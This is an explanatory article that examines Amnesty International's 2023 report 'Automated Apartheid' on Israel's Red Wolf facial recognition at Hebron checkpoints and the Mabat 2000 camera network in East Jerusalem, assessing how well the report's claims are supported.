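# Red Wolf at Hebron's checkpoints and Amnesty International's 2023 report "Automated Apartheid"

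## What did Amnesty investigate, and how?

Red Wolf is a facial recognition system that, according to the human rights organisation Amnesty International, the Israeli army operates at checkpoints in Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank. Amnesty's report *Automated Apartheid* made the name public on 2 May 2023. It describes cameras that scan Palestinians' faces at the checkpoints, and software that helps decide who may pass by checking each face against a database containing only Palestinians. The research also covered East Jerusalem, where the Israeli police run a camera network called Mabat 2000. Amnesty chose these two cities because they are the only ones in the occupied Palestinian territories with Israeli settlements inside their urban areas.

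### Hebron and its checkpoints

In January 1997 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the *Protocol Concerning the Redeployment in Hebron* (1997), which split the city in two. The Palestinian police took over security in the larger part, H1, which makes up 80% of the city according to *Israel/OPT* (2023), Amnesty International's press release for the report. Israel kept "all powers and responsibilities for internal security and public order" in the smaller part, H2, which includes the Old City.

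Amnesty International describes H2 as under full Israeli administrative and military control, which is less precise than the agreement. Article 10 gave the Palestinian side civil powers in H2, except those relating to Israelis and their property. The Palestinian municipality was therefore meant to handle matters such as planning, while the Israeli army handled security. Amnesty points out that in practice the Civil Administration, a branch of Israel's Defence Ministry, also processes Palestinians' work and travel permits.

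Israel reduced the municipality's planning authority in 2026. *Israel Revokes Palestinian Planning Authority in Central Hebron* (2026), by Peace Now, an Israeli group that opposes the settlements, describes a 10 June decision that gave a Civil Administration council control of planning and construction for settler property and eight religious sites. Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich called this the cancellation of the Hebron agreement. The Foreign Ministry disagreed, saying in a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post that "no changes were made" beyond the planning decision. The dispute does not affect the checkpoints, which Israel operates under security powers it has held all along.

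About 33,000 Palestinians live in H2, as do Israeli settlers in at least seven enclaves in and around the Old City. Amnesty International puts the number of settlers at 850 in its summary and at about 800 later in the report. A published footnote gives a range of 700 to 1,000 and still contains an editor's request for more recent numbers.

Article 9 of the *Protocol Concerning the Redeployment in Hebron* set out a shared goal of movement through the city "without obstacles or barriers". But in 2015, during a wave of what Amnesty calls "alleged, attempted and actual" stabbing attacks on soldiers and settlers, Israel declared most of H2 a closed military zone and admitted only Palestinians it had registered as residents. Palestinians who lived there therefore had to be on a list to go home well before anyone reported face-scanning at the turnstiles.

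Palestinians in H2 depend on the checkpoints to reach work, schools, clinics and shops. Amnesty International notes that settlers travel on different roads and need not use the checkpoints. A camera at a checkpoint turnstile will therefore scan almost only Palestinians, whatever software it uses.

Only some of the 33,000 live in the part of H2 with strict movement rules. *Movement and Access in the West Bank* (2026), by the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, puts the Palestinian population of that part at about 7,000. Since October 2023 only registered residents have been able to enter it, through three main checkpoints that open from 07:00 to 20:00. In December 2025 OCHA counted 34 constantly staffed checkpoints in H2, out of 89 in the whole West Bank. Amnesty used OCHA's 2019 count for H2, which was 21.

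The army has also carried out two large operations in Hebron in 2026. In January it put about 25,000 residents of H2 under curfew, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update #354* (2026). The stated aim was to dismantle militant infrastructure and seize weapons. On 23 October Palestinian gunmen killed two soldiers at a Hebron checkpoint. The ten-day operation that followed displaced more than 3,000 people, according to UN figures reported in Reuters' *Displaced Palestinians return to damaged Hebron quarter as Israeli troops withdraw* (2026).

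### East Jerusalem

East Jerusalem has a different legal status. Israel annexed it, formalised the annexation in a 1980 law, and treats it as part of its capital. Amnesty considers the annexation illegal. According to OCHA's summary, the International Court of Justice found in a July 2024 advisory opinion that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory, including East Jerusalem, was unlawful.

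Palestinians in Hebron live under military orders, whereas those in East Jerusalem live under Israeli civil law as permanent residents. The authorities can revoke this status if a person cannot prove that Jerusalem is the centre of their life. Amnesty International cites an OCHA figure of more than 14,500 revocations since 1967.

The forces also differ. The police who run Mabat 2000 belong to the Ministry of National Security, while the soldiers at Hebron's checkpoints belong to the Ministry of Defence. Each force has its own equipment, so evidence that the army recognises faces at a turnstile in Hebron does not show that the police do so with cameras on lampposts in the Old City.

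### What "facial recognition" means here

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a string of numbers and measures how close that string is to others it has stored. If two strings are closer than a threshold the operator has chosen, the software reports a match.

One-to-one recognition makes a single comparison, as when an airport gate checks whether a traveller's face and passport photograph show the same person. One-to-many recognition (written 1:n) compares a face with every entry in a database to identify the person, who need not present a document and may never learn that the search took place. Someone must first have added the person's face and name to the database, a step called enrolment, though some systems enrol unknown faces automatically.

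The two also have very different error rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Someone travelling on a stranger's passport would then get through the airport gate once in a million attempts. A search through n entries involves n comparisons, and if these are independent, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about 3% for a database of 33,000 people, the Palestinian population of H2, and about 97% for 3.4 million, the Palestinian population of the West Bank including East Jerusalem. Operators can set a stricter threshold to reduce false matches, but then the software misses more of the people who are in the database.

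Amnesty International investigated only one-to-many facial recognition, not one-to-one checks. One-to-many systems collect biometric data from everyone in view, without individual suspicion. Amnesty classes this as indiscriminate mass surveillance and considers it disproportionate in all cases.

Facial recognition at a checkpoint is one-to-one if a soldier takes an identity card and a camera compares the holder's face with the record for that card. It is one-to-many if the camera identifies the person without the card. The two may look much the same to the person in the turnstile, so residents' accounts alone can seldom show which kind is in use.

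### Where the report came from

*Automated Apartheid* is part of Ban the Scan, Amnesty's campaign for a worldwide ban on one-to-many facial recognition. The campaign had already covered New York and Hyderabad, India. The 2023 report also builds on one from February 2022, in which Amnesty concluded that Israel's treatment of Palestinians amounts to apartheid under international law.

Amnesty therefore held both of its main legal positions before its researchers travelled to Hebron. Under those positions, any confirmed use of one-to-many recognition on Palestinians would count as a violation, however accurate the software. The researchers still had to establish whether the Israeli authorities use the technology, where, and how it affects the people it scans. A reader who rejects the legal positions can still assess those factual findings separately.

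Amnesty International got its factual leads from others. It cites work by the British group Privacy International and a 2018 study of the Old City's cameras by Who Profits, a research centre that tracks companies' involvement in the occupation. It also cites a 2020 article on the Israeli army's own website about new sensors in the Hebron operations room. In November 2021 the Washington Post described Wolf Pack, a military database of West Bank Palestinians, and Blue Wolf, the phone app soldiers use to photograph people and look them up. That same month Amnesty learned of face-scanning at Hebron's checkpoints from soldiers' testimonies collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation of army veterans. East Jerusalem drew attention because researchers told Amnesty that cameras had multiplied there after mass protests in May 2021 against the planned eviction of seven Palestinian families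 from the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood.

### How the researchers worked

Amnesty did desk research from October 2021 to March 2022, using open sources and some interviews, and chose its sites at the end of that period. Early in 2022 it set up an advisory committee of about six academics, lawyers, campaigners and activists, who helped frame the questions and find witnesses.

In May and June 2022, Amnesty's researchers interviewed 21 people in person, seven in Hebron and 14 in East Jerusalem. They were aged 25 to 55 and included residents, activists, students and local experts. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers worked from a list of topics but let the conversation depart from it. The report gives all the Palestinian interviewees pseudonyms. Amnesty compared their accounts with its own observations and with court decisions, company brochures, budget data and UN reports.

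Amnesty obtained testimony from inside the army through Breaking the Silence. It included accounts from a commander and two officers who had served in early 2022, and older testimonies that Breaking the Silence had already published. Amnesty also spoke to five international experts on biometric surveillance, some of whom also knew about earlier techniques of this kind in apartheid South Africa.

Amnesty's Digital Verification Corps, which authenticates footage from social media, confirmed that 39 videos were genuine. Fifteen show Palestinians being detained while surveillance technology appeared to be in use for registration, identification or recording. The locations that Amnesty lists are all in East Jerusalem, so the videos are not evidence of what happens at Hebron's checkpoints. Authentication can also confirm only that an incident took place, not what software a camera or phone was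 running.

For the camera survey, researchers walked two routes in May 2022 with a 360-degree camera that logged its position by GPS. One led from Sheikh Jarrah to the Damascus Gate, the other from the gate through the Old City to the Armenian quarter. Nadera Shalhoub-Kevorkian, a law professor at the Hebrew University who lives in the Old City, went with them. For the Silwan neighbourhood, Amnesty relied on camera data from a research project at Tampere University in Finland.

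Amnesty's researchers could not survey Hebron systematically because of fears for staff safety, so they relied on field notes and, where possible, phone pictures. They concentrated on Checkpoint 56, the fortified crossing between H1 and Shuhada Street, where they counted at least 24 surveillance devices.

### How far the design can carry the claims

Amnesty chose sites where earlier reports had said the technology was in use. This is a sensible way to find out whether a practice exists, because one well-documented checkpoint is enough to show that it does. It does not show how common the practice is across the West Bank, and Amnesty does not claim that it does. Amnesty excluded the rest of the West Bank, Gaza and Israel for reasons of security, resources and access.

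The interviewees were not a random sample. The advisory committee helped identify potential witnesses, and Amnesty sought people who were routinely affected by surveillance. Some were activists, whom soldiers may recognise and stop more often than their neighbours. Amnesty gives the interviewees' ages and cities but not the number of activists, so the size of this effect is unknown. The interviews are good evidence of how surveillance feels to the people who are watched most, but seven people in Hebron cannot represent 33,000.

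Three of the advisers named in the acknowledgements also supplied material for the research. Breaking the Silence provided the soldiers' accounts, the Tampere project provided the Silwan data, and Who Profits provided one of the studies that prompted the investigation. Agreement between these sources is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected sources would be, though the overlap doesn't make the material wrong, and few other organisations could have provided it. Amnesty decided not to approach Israeli officials during the research, so it had no official account to test these sources against.

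The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody on the project had access to the software. A resident can report that a soldier looked at a screen and sent her back, but not what the screen showed. The soldier can describe the screen, but probably not how the program reached its answer. A photograph of a camera proves only that the camera is there. When the testimony and photographs fit together, they make a good case that face-scanning takes place, which is the kind of claim this research design supports best.

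Amnesty's evidence cannot establish Red Wolf's error rate, which would require running known faces through the system or obtaining its logs. It also cannot show how often soldiers refuse people passage, which would require a long count at the turnstiles. Even a reliable count would not show how many refusals were due to Red Wolf, because soldiers were already turning away unregistered Palestinians under the 2015 closure, and Amnesty had no comparison figures from before the system arrived.

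## How does Red Wolf work, and how well is that established?

Israel has used biometrics to control Palestinians' movement since 1999, when its forces began testing a system called Basel. The Defence Ministry developed Basel to recognise Palestinian workers entering and leaving the occupied territories. It began in Gaza and later came to the West Bank. The systems that Amnesty International describes as the background to Red Wolf cover far more people than these workers.

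### Wolf Pack and Blue Wolf

Wolf Pack, the army's database, is meant to hold a profile of every Palestinian in the West Bank, with their name, address, photographs, relatives, permits, licence plates and whether they are wanted by the authorities. A former soldier on the staff of Breaking the Silence told Amnesty International in May 2022 that the profiles include whatever the Civil Administration collects. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, shares control of the information and decides, among other things, whom soldiers should arrest.

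Soldiers used to consult Wolf Pack by telephone. After stopping someone, a soldier called a "war room", where an operator looked up the person's profile and said whether the person could cross or was due for arrest. According to Breaking the Silence, soldiers often held people for a very long time while waiting for an answer.

Blue Wolf removed the need for the call by showing the record on the soldier's phone. According to a first sergeant's testimony from Hebron in 2020, it can also show an instruction to detain, arrest or release. Soldiers use the same app to add to the database. The sergeant described calling passers-by over for an identity check in order to photograph them, and said their pictures would then come up immediately at the next encounter.

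Commanders encouraged this with a contest. Two soldiers who served in Hebron in 2020 said that the app ranked units by how many faces they had photographed, and that commanders gave prizes to the best battalion. The highest weekly count appears to have been above 1,000 faces. Such a ranking rewards soldiers for photographing people who are not suspected of anything.

The evidence for Blue Wolf is strong. The Washington Post (2021) interviewed two former soldiers about it and drew on accounts that they and four others had given to Breaking the Silence. The newspaper estimated that the number of people photographed was at least well into the thousands. Amnesty's military testimony also came through Breaking the Silence, so the two investigations are not fully independent. But the army has acknowledged that the programme exists, though not that it uses facial recognition.

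Soldiers have also photographed Palestinians' faces inside their homes. In "intelligence mapping" raids, soldiers enter homes at night to record who lives there and the building's layout, without suspecting the occupants of any offence. On 3 September 2021, the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem filmed soldiers lining up a family, including children, to photograph them. Amnesty International notes that the head of the army's Central Command had ordered such raids to stop.

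### The "smart city"

The army's fixed cameras in Hebron belong to what it calls a smart city programme. In November 2020 the army said on its website that the new equipment could identify individuals and detect objects and sounds, and that soldiers could respond faster and at lower cost. The army had adapted parts of the system from Gaza.

One resident told reporters in 2021 that there were cameras about every 100 metres in his neighbourhood near the Ibrahimi mosque. In another account from that year, soldiers came to a house because a girl had dropped a teaspoon from the balcony. That story fits the army's description of object and sound detection, but it doesn't show whether the street cameras recognise faces. In its inventory of Hebron's equipment, Amnesty International attributes facial recognition only to cameras at checkpoints.

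### Through the turnstile

The fullest account of the checkpoint software comes from an Israeli commander who served in Hebron. Breaking the Silence published his testimony as "The computer already knows them", and the New Israel Fund, a US-based funder of Israeli civil society groups, has published what appears to be another translation. Together, the two versions give enough detail to trace one person's passage through a checkpoint.

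When a resident walks into the checkpoint, ten or more cameras photograph her face before she reaches the soldier, and the software looks for a match among its stored faces. Her face then appears on the soldier's computer. If she crosses often, the screen may show green before she has taken out her identity card, and she goes through.

Red means that the authorities want the person for arrest. The soldier must lock down the whole checkpoint and call for someone to take the person away. The commander said this had never happened to him, because wanted people know other ways across. He had never seen a yellow result either, and attributed that colour to a computer bug. Almost everyone was green or had no identity card, and he sent back those without a card.

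Red Wolf performs one-to-many recognition, since the screen can turn green before a person shows a card. Two residents' accounts match the commander's. Safaa, who lives just past Checkpoint 56, told Amnesty International that soldiers tell her who she is without seeing any papers. Hamad said that he had recently passed without showing his. A soldier who works the same turnstile for weeks may come to know people by sight, so the residents' accounts would not be enough on their own. They are persuasive because the commander describes software that would produce the experience they report.

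Amnesty International (2023) presented the soldiers' testimony in its press release as corroboration of its own findings. However, the testimony is the main evidence for Red Wolf's inner workings, and the residents corroborate it. Amnesty says two other soldiers, unconnected with the commander, independently confirmed his account, but it quotes only him when describing Red Wolf. The published detail therefore depends largely on his description of his own shifts.

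### Who refuses passage?

Amnesty International writes that the system "may deny" entry to someone whose face it does not recognise, and that decisions about passage "could" happen automatically, with no room for human intervention. It bases this on interviews with five people who suspected that facial recognition controlled the checkpoint and sent information to the soldiers.

The commander instead describes a soldier at a screen who turns people back himself, and the reason he gives is a missing identity card, not an unfamiliar face. He does not describe a computer locking the gate. Amnesty therefore raises automatic refusal as a possibility, but has no witness who has seen it from the inside. If a soldier always obeyed the colour on the screen, the effect on the person waiting would be much the same, but the army could change the outcome by changing his orders, without changing the software.

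The commander also said that recognition shortens the crossing, at least in theory. That is plausible for people who get a green light, especially compared with waiting for the war room to answer, but it depends on the army having already stored their faces.

### How the system learns a face

When the cameras photograph someone the software does not recognize, the soldier can link the picture to the person's identity card number, either on the spot or later. The software can then compare new photographs with the identified one, and the person can come up green. The commander said his battalion held a competition for entering the most new names, similar to the contest over Blue Wolf.

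Amnesty International describes this as training the algorithm, so that in time it recognises previously unknown faces without human help. The commander also spoke of teaching the system, but what he described need not change the algorithm, since attaching a number to a photograph simply adds an entry to the list of faces the software searches. If a soldier enters the wrong number, the software links the face to somebody else's record, and a contest for the most names encourages soldiers to hurry. There is no reported case of such a mistake, though a resident would have little means of discovering one.

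The claim that people are added to the database without their consent is well supported. The commander said the cameras photograph everyone who passes, and residents have to pass to get home. How long the army keeps the pictures is unknown, but it must keep them for some time if a soldier can return to them later.

Residents and humanitarian workers told Amnesty International about an earlier, more open form of enrolment. In 2019 soldiers began summoning residents of H2 to Checkpoint 56, after removing everyone who was not a registered resident, including visiting relatives. They called people in several times and took several pictures of each person, apparently for the checkpoints' facial recognition. Those who refused lost access to their homes. According to the same accounts, the army later registered them anyway without telling them.

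Several people made these serious allegations, some of them from an aid organisation that asked to remain anonymous. Their accounts are good evidence that the summonses took place. The claim of later secret registration is weaker, because the residents could see soldiers taking their pictures but were less able to know what happened to the pictures afterwards.

### When it began, and where the name comes from

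Amnesty International calls Red Wolf a new system and says its researchers learned of face-scanning at the checkpoints during their visit in May 2022. But B'Tselem had reported facial recognition at checkpoints around H2 in September 2019, more than two and a half years earlier. OCHA found that six of the 21 permanently staffed checkpoints it counted that year had turnstiles, metal detectors and facial recognition. The army also fitted Checkpoint 56 with new screening systems in 2019. In November 2021, The Washington Post reported face-scanning cameras in Hebron.

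Amnesty's footnotes date the commander's testimony to 2020, so it also predates the visit. This seems to conflict with Amnesty's description of its methods, which mentions a commander and two officers who served in early 2022. Either Amnesty quotes a different commander on Red Wolf, or one of the dates is wrong.

In the passages that Amnesty quotes, the commander never says "Red Wolf". He talks about "the system" and "the computer". The name appears in Amnesty's footnotes, which label the document a "Red Wolf testimony". Amnesty may well have had good grounds for the label, since Breaking the Silence supplied the testimony and could have asked him. But the quotations don't show whether Red Wolf is the software that the army had been using since about 2019 or a later product that replaced or improved it. If it is a later one, the commander was describing its predecessor, and some details may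 have changed.

The use of facial recognition at checkpoints in H2 is better established than anything specific to Red Wolf. B'Tselem, OCHA, The Washington Post, soldiers and residents support the general claim. The name, and the idea that Red Wolf is a distinct new system, come from Amnesty and its military sources.

### Is Red Wolf connected to Wolf Pack?

Amnesty International sees a "high likelihood" that Red Wolf, Wolf Pack and the Blue Wolf photographs are connected. It reasons that Wolf Pack and Blue Wolf appear to be the main up-to-date sources of information on Palestinians, and that Red Wolf brings up similar information. Elsewhere in the same chapter it says without qualification that Red Wolf "is connected with other larger databases", but the evidence supports only the more cautious wording.

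To show that someone is wanted, the checkpoint computer needs information that Wolf Pack holds, so it is very likely linked to Wolf Pack's records or to a copy of them. A link to Wolf Pack's photographs is less certain. Wolf Pack already had pictures of Palestinians, so if the checkpoint software could search them all, soldiers would have had little reason to train it to recognize faces one by one. Ahmed, a former humanitarian worker who has always lived in H2, made a similar point about the summonses of 2019, saying that the authorities already had biometric records from issuing identity cards. The army may have wanted better pictures than those on file. It may also have been building a separate, smaller collection for the checkpoints.

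The larger that collection is, the more often the software would confuse people. At the earlier illustration's rate of one false match per million comparisons, a search through the roughly 7,000 Palestinians in the most restricted part of H2 would produce a false match about 0.7% of the time, compared with 97% for a database of 3.4 million. To keep the turnstile usable, the army would have good reason to search the smaller database first or set a much stricter threshold for the larger one, but it is not publicly known which it does.

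### What residents experience

Safaa and Hamad passed without showing papers. But Eyad, who lives near the Ibrahimi mosque, told Amnesty International that soldiers can tell a resident on his way home that his name is not in the database and refuse to let him through. He said he expects to be refused every time he approaches the checkpoint.

Eyad's account is good evidence that residents can be barred from home over a database entry, but not that facial recognition was the reason. Amnesty presents it as soldiers appearing to rely on facial recognition to keep people from their homes. But the missing name he describes could equally be a gap in a list of registered residents, and the army has enforced such a list since 2015. A soldier with a printed list could have told him the same thing.

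No error rate for Red Wolf is publicly known. Suppose that Palestinians make 1,000 crossings a day at one checkpoint, and that the software fails to recognise 1% of enrolled faces. The real rate could be far above or below that. Each day, a soldier would have discretion over ten people the software failed to recognise, and could check their cards and wave them through, keep them waiting or send them back. If the failures were random, someone who crossed twice a day would have a 45% chance of at least one failure in 30 days (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). In practice, failures would probably mostly affect people with a poor stored photograph or a changed appearance, who would have the same trouble repeatedly.

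Two activists told Amnesty International that they used to count on soldiers being bored or lenient at Checkpoint 56. Now residents don't know whether a person or a computer will decide. They lose the soldiers' leniency even if the software never makes a mistake.

The phone app may matter more to activists than the turnstile. A member of Youth Against Settlements, a Palestinian group in Hebron, said soldiers' behaviour changes abruptly after they scan a face. On 11 June 2022, he said, a soldier who had been chatting with visitors on a tour scanned the guide's face, then handcuffed him, took him to an abandoned house and threatened to kill him. The sequence suggests that something on the phone prompted the soldier, but what it displayed is unknown.

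The same chapter describes other hardships that have less to do with face recognition. Ahmed showed the researchers how far along his own street Palestinians can go. According to OCHA, the detour around the closed stretch turns a walk of 100 to 200 metres into about three kilometres. Palestinians would have to make that detour even if there were no cameras. Hamad said that cameras in his neighbourhood turn towards windows and doors, and residents cover them to block the view. Cameras pointed at homes invade privacy even if they can't identify anyone.

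### Rolling Stone and Amazon

Since the war in Gaza began in October 2023, residents have described heavier surveillance in Hebron. Umm Nasser, who lives above the Abu al-Rish checkpoint, told a reporter that rotating cameras on a rooftop terrace "follow our every move", according to the Kuwait Times. Brumfiel, a science correspondent who visited Hebron in 2024, reported that the city's cameras identify people by their faces. Both accounts suggest that the surveillance continues, but they add little about the software at the turnstiles. No newer soldier's testimony about Red Wolf appears to have become public.

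The most important recent disclosure concerns a different part of the army, a department called Rolling Stone. On 16 November 2026 The Guardian published an investigation by Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham, which reported that the department had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in the early months of the war. In early 2024 the department told Amazon it wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, the company's image analysis service, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*.

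The department takes its name from a system that the army uses widely as a central database on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026). The system holds millions of identity-card photographs, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The Guardian drew on leaked documents and military sources but did not reproduce the documents, so outsiders cannot check them.

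Neither the army nor Amazon's cloud division denied the upload in its reply to the press. The army declined to discuss any contracts or services that support its operations when The Jerusalem Post asked about the report. Amazon's cloud division told The Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers and would not discuss a customer without that customer's consent. It also rejected an allegation that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, saying that customers regularly visit for briefings and meetings.

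The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation does not mention Red Wolf, and the reported facts do not establish a link to it. The army routinely photographed Palestinians at checkpoints in Gaza after its ground forces went in, but ynet says it is unclear whether the uploaded pictures came from there. The total is close to the Palestinian population of the West Bank, but this does not establish whose faces are in the pictures, because one person may appear in many of them and the department's records also cover Gaza.

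The disclosure is relevant to Hebron because by early 2024 the army had a central collection of photographs that included West Bank Palestinians, and access to commercial face-search software. With these it could in principle identify someone at a turnstile whom no soldier had enrolled there. It is unknown whether the army has connected either to the checkpoints.

According to Bureau of AI, the documents do not show what accuracy thresholds the army applied or whether people reviewed the matches. The New York Times had earlier reported that facial recognition in Gaza sometimes misidentified civilians as militants. Those errors are weak evidence of Red Wolf's accuracy, because the army there was trying to pick out faces in crowds and drone footage. Someone in a Hebron turnstile stands still in front of several cameras at close range, which makes recognition much easier.

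## Which cameras watch East Jerusalem, and do they recognise faces?

Cameras in Jerusalem's Old City film people walking through crowded alleys, often from above and in changing light, which makes faces harder to recognise than at Hebron's turnstiles, where the army uses a separate system. There is also less evidence that the Jerusalem cameras recognise faces, partly because several bodies own them.

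### How Mabat 2000 grew

The police set up Mabat 2000 shortly before 2000. In Yanovsky's ynet profile, *Jerusalem's Mabat 2000* (2015), the unit's commander said it was set up because of a coming visit by the Pope and attacks on Jews in the Old City. C. Mer Group, a company founded by a former Israeli intelligence officer, won the tender to install and maintain the system, according to Who Profits' *"Big Brother" in Jerusalem's Old City* (2018). In 2016 the company won a ten-year contract, worth 30 million shekels, to provide sharper video and software to analyse it.

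In June 2014 the government approved Resolution 1775, a plan for policing and economic development in Jerusalem that called for more cameras. The police plan for 2015 set aside 48.9 million shekels (about $13.6 million) for cameras and surveillance technology. Under the same resolution, the police began Mabat Kedem, a network of cameras that read licence plates in the Palestinian neighbourhoods outside the Old City.

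The government's plans first included facial recognition in July 2017, when it announced a 100-million-shekel upgrade. According to Who Profits, the upgrade was to include software to recognise faces, detect concealed weapons and bring up profiles of passers-by. Amnesty International also mentions predictive tools and watch lists, which alert the police when a particular person comes into view. Who Profits relies on Israeli press reports of 25 July, the day Israel tried to replace metal detectors at the Al-Aqsa mosque with cameras. Protests forced it to take those cameras down within two days. Press reports from that time are good evidence of what the government intended, but they can't show what the police later installed.

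Who Profits describes the further 400 million shekels as a one-time addition to the police budget for a broad plan. The plan included new police stations in two Palestinian neighbourhoods, more patrols, and Mabat Jerusalem, a project to link cameras across the whole city to one command centre. Amnesty International cites Who Profits but says the government allocated the money to Mabat 2000. Nobody has published the share that went to cameras, so the sum is weaker evidence of expansion than Amnesty's account suggests.

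The government does not seem to have announced another expansion of Mabat 2000 in 2025 or 2026, though it has continued to invest in policing the area. In July 2026 ministers were expected to approve a 28-million-shekel Border Police base in the Muslim Quarter, but Israel National News' *Government to approve new police compound in eastern Jerusalem* (2026) mentions no cameras in the plan.

### What turns a camera into a recognition camera

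A camera can feed a facial recognition system if its pictures are detailed enough and it is connected to a computer with matching software and a collection of known faces to search. Amnesty International reasons that any sufficiently sharp camera connected to Mabat 2000 could extend the system's facial recognition. That is right if the police run the software, and they could then add recognition to existing cameras without changing the cameras or anything else visible from the street.

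The police have had a large collection of faces to search. Israel's State Comptroller found in May 2020 that they received a full copy of the Transport Ministry's driving-licence photographs every day, according to Goldschmidt's *The Use of Identification and Monitoring Technologies in Public Space* (2020), a Hebrew-language review for the Knesset's research centre. The copy would have included photographs of Palestinians in East Jerusalem who held Israeli licences. A transport minister had by then decided to abolish the collection, and officials were still studying the consequences.

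Israel's privacy authority told Goldschmidt that the police and defence bodies used facial recognition, but did not say where. The police gave him only a very general answer and asked him not to publish it. Shomrim's *Revealed* investigated the 6,600 cameras that police operate nationwide. In it, however, Gan-Mor, who directs a democracy project at Reichman University, said the police had no authority to operate facial recognition but were already buying hardware for it.

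Amnesty International has no witness for the Old City comparable to the army commander who described the screen at a Hebron checkpoint. Its closest evidence is a video from 11 May 2022, in which an officer with a tablet asks a detained man on Al-Wad Street to take off his cap. She may have been scanning his face, but with a handheld device, so the video is little evidence of what the fixed cameras can do. Sara, who lives in the Silwan neighbourhood, said a police commander greeted her brother by his full name, though the two had never met. This is only weak evidence of facial recognition, because officers can also learn names from files, informants or earlier arrests.

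The police have probably tried facial recognition on Old City cameras, given the announced upgrade and the privacy authority's statement. Amnesty goes further, calling Mabat 2000 "a vast facial recognition system", but it has not shown how many cameras feed the matching software or whether the software runs continuously.

### The commander's 95 percent

The best-known figure for Mabat 2000's performance comes from Doron Turgeman, then the police commander for the Old City, who told Yanovsky in November 2015, "We have a 95 percent identification rate." He can't have been measuring the facial recognition upgrade, because the government didn't announce it until almost two years later.

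He may have been talking about how much the cameras can see rather than whether they can identify people. In August 2016 Turgeman used nearly the same words about the cameras' reach, saying that the police were "approaching 95% coverage" (Yanovsky, *More security cameras to be added in Jerusalem flash points*). Coverage is the share of public space that the cameras can see, so a camera could cover an entire alley without its software recognising anybody in it.

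The 2015 article also describes how the unit's officers used the cameras to find an attacker by eye. After a stabbing at the Damascus Gate, an officer searched one camera's footage after another for the man's sideburns, bag and shoes. She and a colleague later recognised him on screen when he returned to the scene, and they directed police to him. According to the police, he had also carried out an earlier, unsolved stabbing.

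Amnesty International mentions Turgeman's figure without explaining what it measures. It also says media reported in November 2022 that Mabat 2000 had identified a Palestinian engineering student as a suspect before he reached the Muslim Quarter, but it cites the 2015 article, which contains no such case. Even if the reports are accurate, an officer watching the screens could have picked him out without facial recognition.

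In March 2023 Israeli forces killed Mohammed Elasibi, a 26-year-old Palestinian, near the Chain Gate. The police said no security camera covered the spot, but former senior police officials found that hard to believe of an area "flooded with cameras".

### Police, municipal and settler cameras

The Jerusalem municipality has its own camera network in both the west and east of the city. In 2020 it told Goldschmidt that it had about 1,000 cameras, used no facial recognition on them and shared no camera data with other bodies. About 100 of the cameras fed servers whose software learned what was normal in a place and flagged anything unusual, such as a crowd gathering or an object left behind. Amnesty International reports that these servers can "analyse data", which is accurate but could suggest facial recognition.

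The municipality's assurances are its own account and are six years old. Who Profits had reported a plan to connect 250 municipal cameras to Mabat Jerusalem. According to the Russian-language news site Israelinfo (2026), police have watched municipal cameras in Israel since 2023 under agreements with city governments, and a Tel Aviv judge found no legal basis for this practice in September 2026, though the case did not concern Jerusalem. Jerusalem's network has also grown, and a chart by the State Comptroller of Israel (2024) appears to show 3,800 cameras in 2024.

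Private guards run another set of cameras. The Housing Ministry pays security companies to protect about 3,500 settlers in the Old City and nearby Palestinian neighbourhoods, and Who Profits found that the guards operated video cameras as part of the job. The ministry's 2012 tender required the companies to connect to the police communications system and follow police orders on patrols. The ministry also paid for 136 cameras on the Mount of Olives. The police planned to join these to 160 of their own and link them to Mabat Jerusalem.

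Settlers also put up cameras. Jawad Siyam, who directs a community centre in Silwan, told Amnesty International that the police have access to every camera there, whoever installed it. He pointed out that a court used recordings from them in 2011, after settlers accused him of assault. But a court can obtain recordings from a private owner after the event, so his example does not show that the police watch those cameras live. He also said the authorities never handed over footage that residents requested after settlers' guards killed Palestinian youths.

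Outsiders cannot easily tell these networks apart. Who Profits could not work out which Old City cameras belonged to the police and which to private companies, and the police rejected its freedom of information request.

### How many cameras are there?

Published counts of the police cameras in the Old City are fairly close. Dorris's *The eyes of the Old City* gave 320 in 2013, and Yanovsky gave about 400 in 2015. A police spokesman still gave 320 in August 2016, according to Eisenbud's *Jerusalem Intelligence Center Provides Rapid Response to Terrorist Attacks*. Who Profits also gave 400, and repeated it in a company profile updated in March 2022.

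Amnesty's press release refers to "thousands" of cameras. "Automated Apartheid" says the police command centre is connected to at least 1,000, which is also the municipality's count for the entire city. Amnesty may have conflated the police and municipal networks. Who Profits lists 968 cameras for Mabat Jerusalem, including those on main roads and along the light rail line. With the 400 in the Old City, the police would have had just under 1,400 across Jerusalem if they had completed the project as planned. The total could have passed 2,000 since then, especially if the police gained access to the larger municipal network, but no published count shows this.

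"Thousands" is more plausible if it counts cameras of all owners. Amnesty International estimated from its two filmed walks that there were one to two cameras every five metres. The stretch from Sheikh Jarrah to the Damascus Gate is about two kilometres, which implies 400 to 800 cameras on that stretch alone. These would include cameras belonging to shops, homes and settlers, and the estimate doesn't show how many are connected to the police.

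An earlier count suggests that measured camera density depends heavily on which cameras are included. In 2018 Who Profits counted only cameras from the Italian brand VideoTec, the most common on the streets leading to Al-Aqsa. It found 49 on three Old City streets totalling 1,440 metres, or about one every 29 metres. At Amnesty's rate, the same streets would have 288 to 576 cameras. New installations may explain part of the difference, but Amnesty also counted cameras of every make and owner.

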